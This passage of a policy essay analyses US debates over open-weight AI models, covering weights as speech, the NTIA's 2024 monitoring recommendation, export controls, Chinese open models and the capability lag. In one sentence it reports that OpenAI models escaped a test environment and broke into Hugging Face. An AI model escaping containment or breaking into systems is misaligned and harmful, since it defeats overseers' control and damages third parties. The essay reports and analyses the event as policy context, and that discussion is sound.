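Courts have had few chances to decide whether model weights are speech. The Biden administration planned an export-control category for weights, but the Commerce Department rescinded the rule in May 2025, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog.

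In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic temporarily shut the models down. EFF, the digital rights group that had represented Bernstein, objected that code is still speech, but conceded that cybersecurity risks might eventually justify limited rules. The controls restricted access to closed models, so they did not test whether the First Amendment protects publishing weights.

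Dean Ball, a former Mercatus research fellow, also wants courts to protect the creation, distribution and use of frontier AI. But in remarks quoted in Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, he dismissed "code is speech" as "copium", slang for a comforting delusion. He urged lawyers to look for better test cases and warned that national security would make them hard to win.

That October, Cato argued in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026) that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and that this endangers protected expression. That argument does not depend on model weights being speech.

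Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how unsettled those limits are. After the company refused to allow "all lawful uses" of its models, the government ordered agencies to stop using them and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Legal Theory Blog's *Lee on Constitutional Rights for Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that a California district court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding, among other things, that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company. On 25 September, a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different statute and rejected the same constitutional claims. Winning both cases would not necessarily establish anything about model weights.

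Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but he argues that any licensing regime for them should include First Amendment protections without waiting for the courts to decide. Under a licensing regime, officials can suppress a publication by delaying a decision on the application. When the government licenses speech, courts have generally required definite standards, quick decisions and prompt judicial review. A licensing law for weights could include all of these with little added burden, and developers would benefit even if a court later held that weights are not speech.

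## Did the NTIA agree, and how have the arguments fared since?

In July 2024 the NTIA gave the four groups the result they wanted without accepting their reasons. It advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time", the same words Gulker and colleagues had used. But it found that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future, and it wanted the government to be ready to impose them.

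### What the agency recommended

NTIA considered three policies. The government could restrict the release of weights, monitor the models and prepare to respond, or stand back and perhaps promote openness. Standing back was closest to what the groups had asked for. The agency granted that it would burden developers least, but thought it would leave officials unable to understand new risks or prepare for them. It chose monitoring, in three steps:

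1. **Collect evidence.** The government should do its own research, pay for outside research, and encourage audits of leading models, or require them where it has the authority. It should also decide which models need testing before anyone publishes their weights.
2. **Evaluate the evidence.** For each risk, officials should choose indicators and set thresholds in advance. They should also track how long open models take to match closed ones.
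3. **Act.** If a threshold is crossed and the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits, the government should consider restricting access to models or taking some other measure, such as controlling physical materials.

An appendix illustrates the method with a hypothetical weapon built with a model's help. The two indicators are how much training the builder needs and how hard the materials are to get. If someone with a specialised master's degree could build the weapon from materials that anyone may legally buy, the government should consider restricting either the weights or the materials. If building it still required a doctorate and a heavily regulated supplier, the government would do nothing. The agency offered these thresholds only as an example, and it admitted that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of the risks.

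The NTIA agreed with the groups on one important point. It expected that the best place to reduce a risk would often be downstream of the weights, where people use the model. But compulsory audits and tests before release are rules that bind developers before any harm has occurred, which Thierer in particular had opposed. The agency also suggested subsidies for open models, although Thierer and Stout had both wanted the government to stay neutral between open and closed models.

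NTIA's findings on risk were also mixed. It found that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did, though it thought future models might. But it also reported that people were already using open models to make realistic sexual abuse images of children and fake nudes of real adults, which the provider of a closed model can more easily prevent. That contradicts the Reason Foundation's claim that there was no evidence of specific risks beyond those of closed models. The image models involved were too small to count as dual-use foundation models, so a restriction based on the executive order's definition would not have covered them.

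### Did the filings make a difference?

The endnotes barely cite the four groups, apart from mentioning the Abundance Institute's comment on competition. The agency draws more on the coalition letter of 25 March 2024, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society*, citing it in support of the marginal-risk test and quoting it on how open models lower costs for start-ups and researchers.

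The letter is also closer to the final report in substance. Its signers conceded that openness is not always beneficial and could sometimes make risks worse. They asked for better measures of danger than computing power alone, and for remedies fitted to particular harms. The NTIA's recommendations contain counterparts to all of these points. R Street was one of the letter's 23 signing organisations, so it probably had more influence through the letter than through its own filing.

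Citations are a weak measure of influence, though. The agency's note on marginal risk lists more than a dozen other commenters who wanted the same test, including Meta, Microsoft, GitHub and the US Chamber of Commerce. Academic researchers had set out the framework in a paper whose lead author, Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, also signed the letter. The NTIA would therefore probably have reached its conclusion without the four filings.

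### From monitoring to promotion, and then to talk of a ban

The NTIA's report was only advisory. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the Biden executive order that had called for it.

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which favoured openness more than the NTIA had. The administration left developers to choose between open and closed release, and promised a supportive environment for open models. It considered them valuable for start-ups, for businesses with data too sensitive to send to an AI company, and for academic research. It also wanted American open models to become standard around the world. Under the plan, the NTIA would help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. The plan kept some monitoring by assigning a centre in the Commerce Department to evaluate the most advanced models for national security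 risks.

Dean Ball, the former Mercatus fellow, was one of the plan's main drafters. He was a White House adviser from April to August 2025. His career is the most direct documented link between a Koch-funded centre and federal policy on open models, but it does not show that Mercatus shaped the text. The administration would have found plenty of support for the same position elsewhere.

The mood in Washington changed in 2026. In June, a week after the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's most advanced models, Lambert and Xu warned in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (2026) that the government might restrict or even ban open models next, perhaps by accident.

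Then on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models. The models that broke in were closed, but *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that safety advocates worried about what would happen when open models caught up, because users can remove the safeguards from open models.

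Three days later, dozens of companies urged the government not to ban open weights in NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed immediately, and OpenAI and Google signed later. Perrigo noted that Anthropic had not signed.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged caution about open release before a Senate subcommittee in July 2023. He worried mainly about what would happen as models grew more powerful and developers could not control them after release, and he wanted advocates of open release to show how they would solve this problem. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells access to closed models, but the NTIA also observed that developers lose control of models they release openly.

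### Would American limits have stopped China?

R Street argued in 2024 that American limits on open models would not bind foreign developers and would cause the United States to lose its lead. One of these claims has held up better than the other.

Events have mostly supported the first argument. Three Chinese companies have released major open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 in June 2026, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A law against publishing weights in California would not have kept any of these models off the internet. In 2024, NTIA wrote that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models built abroad. Two years later, Chinese labs had become the global default for open weights, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026).

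Washington could not easily block the downloads either. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reviews the available powers. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would restrict American exports to the company but not stop an American from downloading K3. Export rules generally do not cover freely published software. The main law on emergency economic sanctions exempts "informational materials", and courts relied on that exemption in 2020 to block parts of the government's restrictions on TikTok.

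The United States still has some leverage over foreign developers. On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, which means training K3 on Fable's answers. He added that Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. Within hours, the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions. If Kratsios is right, K3 depended on an American model and American chips, and the United States can restrict access to both. Khawam (2026) likewise argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if applied at the right chokepoints.

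Stout doubts that chip controls will do much. He cites research on a 2007 American export rule, which cut imports of the targeted goods in the short term but led the affected Chinese firms to spend more on research and file more patents. He would put the burden on the AI companies instead, because they can see suspicious accounts, payments and patterns of questions. Anthropic had disclosed that three Chinese labs, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The amount of evidence in Anthropic's own records supports Stout's view that AI companies are best placed to stop distillation.

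The claim about America's lead is harder to judge because the United States never restricted the publication of weights. Even without a ban, Chinese labs overtook American ones in open models, while the leading American companies kept their best models closed. A ban might have made things worse, but we can't tell from events since 2024 by how much.

R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026) points out that Zhipu released GLM 5.2 one day after the Commerce Department shut off Anthropic's models. Zhipu's founder publicly used the coincidence. Because a model takes longer than a day to train, the timing shows only that Zhipu had a marketing opportunity, not whether the controls helped China build anything.

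China may also close its models without American pressure. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects the country's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable. If he is right, the first part of R Street's argument will weaken, because an American limit on open weights would achieve more if the strongest foreign developers had already stopped publishing theirs.

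### What a lag of months means

The NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a new ability's first appearance in a closed model and its arrival in an open one. Restricting weights works best during that period, because afterwards the ability is permanently in circulation.

Commenters in 2024 disagreed about how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. Among the estimates NTIA collected, the Center for AI Policy put the lag at about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI at six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, thought the lag was shrinking. It calculated that an open model took about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2 but only about eight to rival GPT-3.5. Meta said nobody could give a general estimate.

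By July 2026 most estimates of the gap between open and closed models were shorter. Perrigo reported that open models were widely seen as three to six months behind the closed models that had attacked Hugging Face, and Stout thought the gap might be quarters rather than years. R Street Institute put Zhipu's GLM 5.2 within one percentage point of leading American models, at about a fifth of the price. Developers may tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks, so a model that is close behind overall may still be much further behind in a particular dangerous skill.

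Even six months is very little time for a government. Biden signed his order in October 2023, and the NTIA took until July 2024, nine months later, to recommend continued monitoring. A restriction would also need a legal basis and a definition of the models covered, and it would probably be challenged in court. A government that starts this work when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability will usually finish after an open model has it too.

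The short lag between closed and open models leaves people who want restrictions little time to act, but it is a worse problem for anyone who wants to wait for harm and punish it afterwards. While only closed models have an ability, their developers can block much of the misuse, so there may be few cases to learn from. More cases appear once open models catch up, and by then nobody can withdraw the weights. This is why the NTIA wanted officials to test closed models and set thresholds early.

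Defenders can also use the time before open models catch up to repair their software. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and carry out multi-step attacks by itself. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access only to a small number of organisations so that they could fix their software first. If a lag of three to six months held for Mythos's abilities, a comparable model would be free to download some time between July and October.

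R Street Institute believes they had much less. It says that the capability spread beyond Project Glasswing within weeks, and that the restriction controlled access to one model but not to what it could do. The ability to find known types of software flaws may spread faster than some other abilities. But even a few weeks' head start helps someone with a flaw to fix, and R Street's evidence on speed is a better argument for fixing flaws quickly than for giving everyone access at once.

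Biological weapons have no equivalent of a software patch, and vaccines and disease surveillance take more than six months to prepare. But a model's text may matter less for these weapons. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that the hard constraints on misuse include practical expertise, laboratory access, materials and equipment. That is a good reason to control materials, as the NTIA also suggested. Expertise is a less reassuring constraint, because a model that can coach a novice through laboratory work would weaken it.

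### The groups in 2026, and Dean Ball's disagreement

The groups that have returned to the subject still oppose restrictions, but they now talk more about China and defence. In July 2026 R Street Institute conceded that open-weight models carry risks, as closed models and operating systems do. It argued that policymakers should ask whether restricting one provider controls access to a capability or just sends people elsewhere to get it. Its main historical evidence is still open-source software such as Linux, which runs all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Like the software figures in the 2024 filings, this evidence shows how useful openness can be, but not whether weights can be made safe after release.

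Cato apparently filed nothing in 2024 but has now taken a clear position. In *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, published on 17 November, Huddleston (2026) argues that policies preventing competitive open-source models from developing in the United States would harm the industry's global competitiveness. Similar views are common outside the Koch network. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* also opposes a ban on Chinese open-weight models, arguing that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation.

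A surprising criticism of open weights came from Ball, who by July 2026 was head of strategic futures at OpenAI. In a widely shared response to Kimi K3, he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI progress. According to Stout, he argued that free models discourage companies from investing in better ones. He also predicted that a world dominated by open weights would end in "full AI communism", with the state supplying AI as public infrastructure. This objection is economic, unlike the worry about misuse that the NTIA examined. It also suits OpenAI's business, although OpenAI signed the industry letter against a ban.

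Stout replied for ICLE on 23 July that free models are little threat to investment if customers keep paying for the most advanced ones. If customers switch, they have decided that the best models are not worth the extra money, which is ordinary competition. Linux copied many functions of Windows and macOS, and companies later built Android and much of cloud computing on it. Profits moved to data, distribution and applications, much as Chilson and Whitehair had predicted for AI in 2024.

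Stout is persuasive about communism, since private companies and volunteers supply open-source software without any help from the state. He is less persuasive about investment. Suppose a company spends $5 billion developing a model, and a rival trains a nearly equal one on the first model's answers for a small fraction of that and gives it away. Customers who switch show only that they would rather not pay for the original research, not that it was worth less than it cost. This is the usual argument for patents. The shorter the lag between the two models, the less time the first company has to earn its money back. Linux is a poor guide here because its programmers wrote their own code. Stout's remedy, better policing of access to closed models, would protect investment against distillation, but not against an open model that a rival had developed independently.

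To limit misuse, Stout wants AI companies to secure their laboratories and monitor their customers, and he wants open models to be widely available for defence. He points out that billions of devices need protection and that few of their owners will pay $200 a month for it. Small open models could check for phishing or review security logs at low cost. In his 2026 article, he does not return to his concession to the NTIA that chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are obvious subjects for regulation. Monitoring customers would not help prevent the misuse of AI for such weapons if the attacker had downloaded the model.
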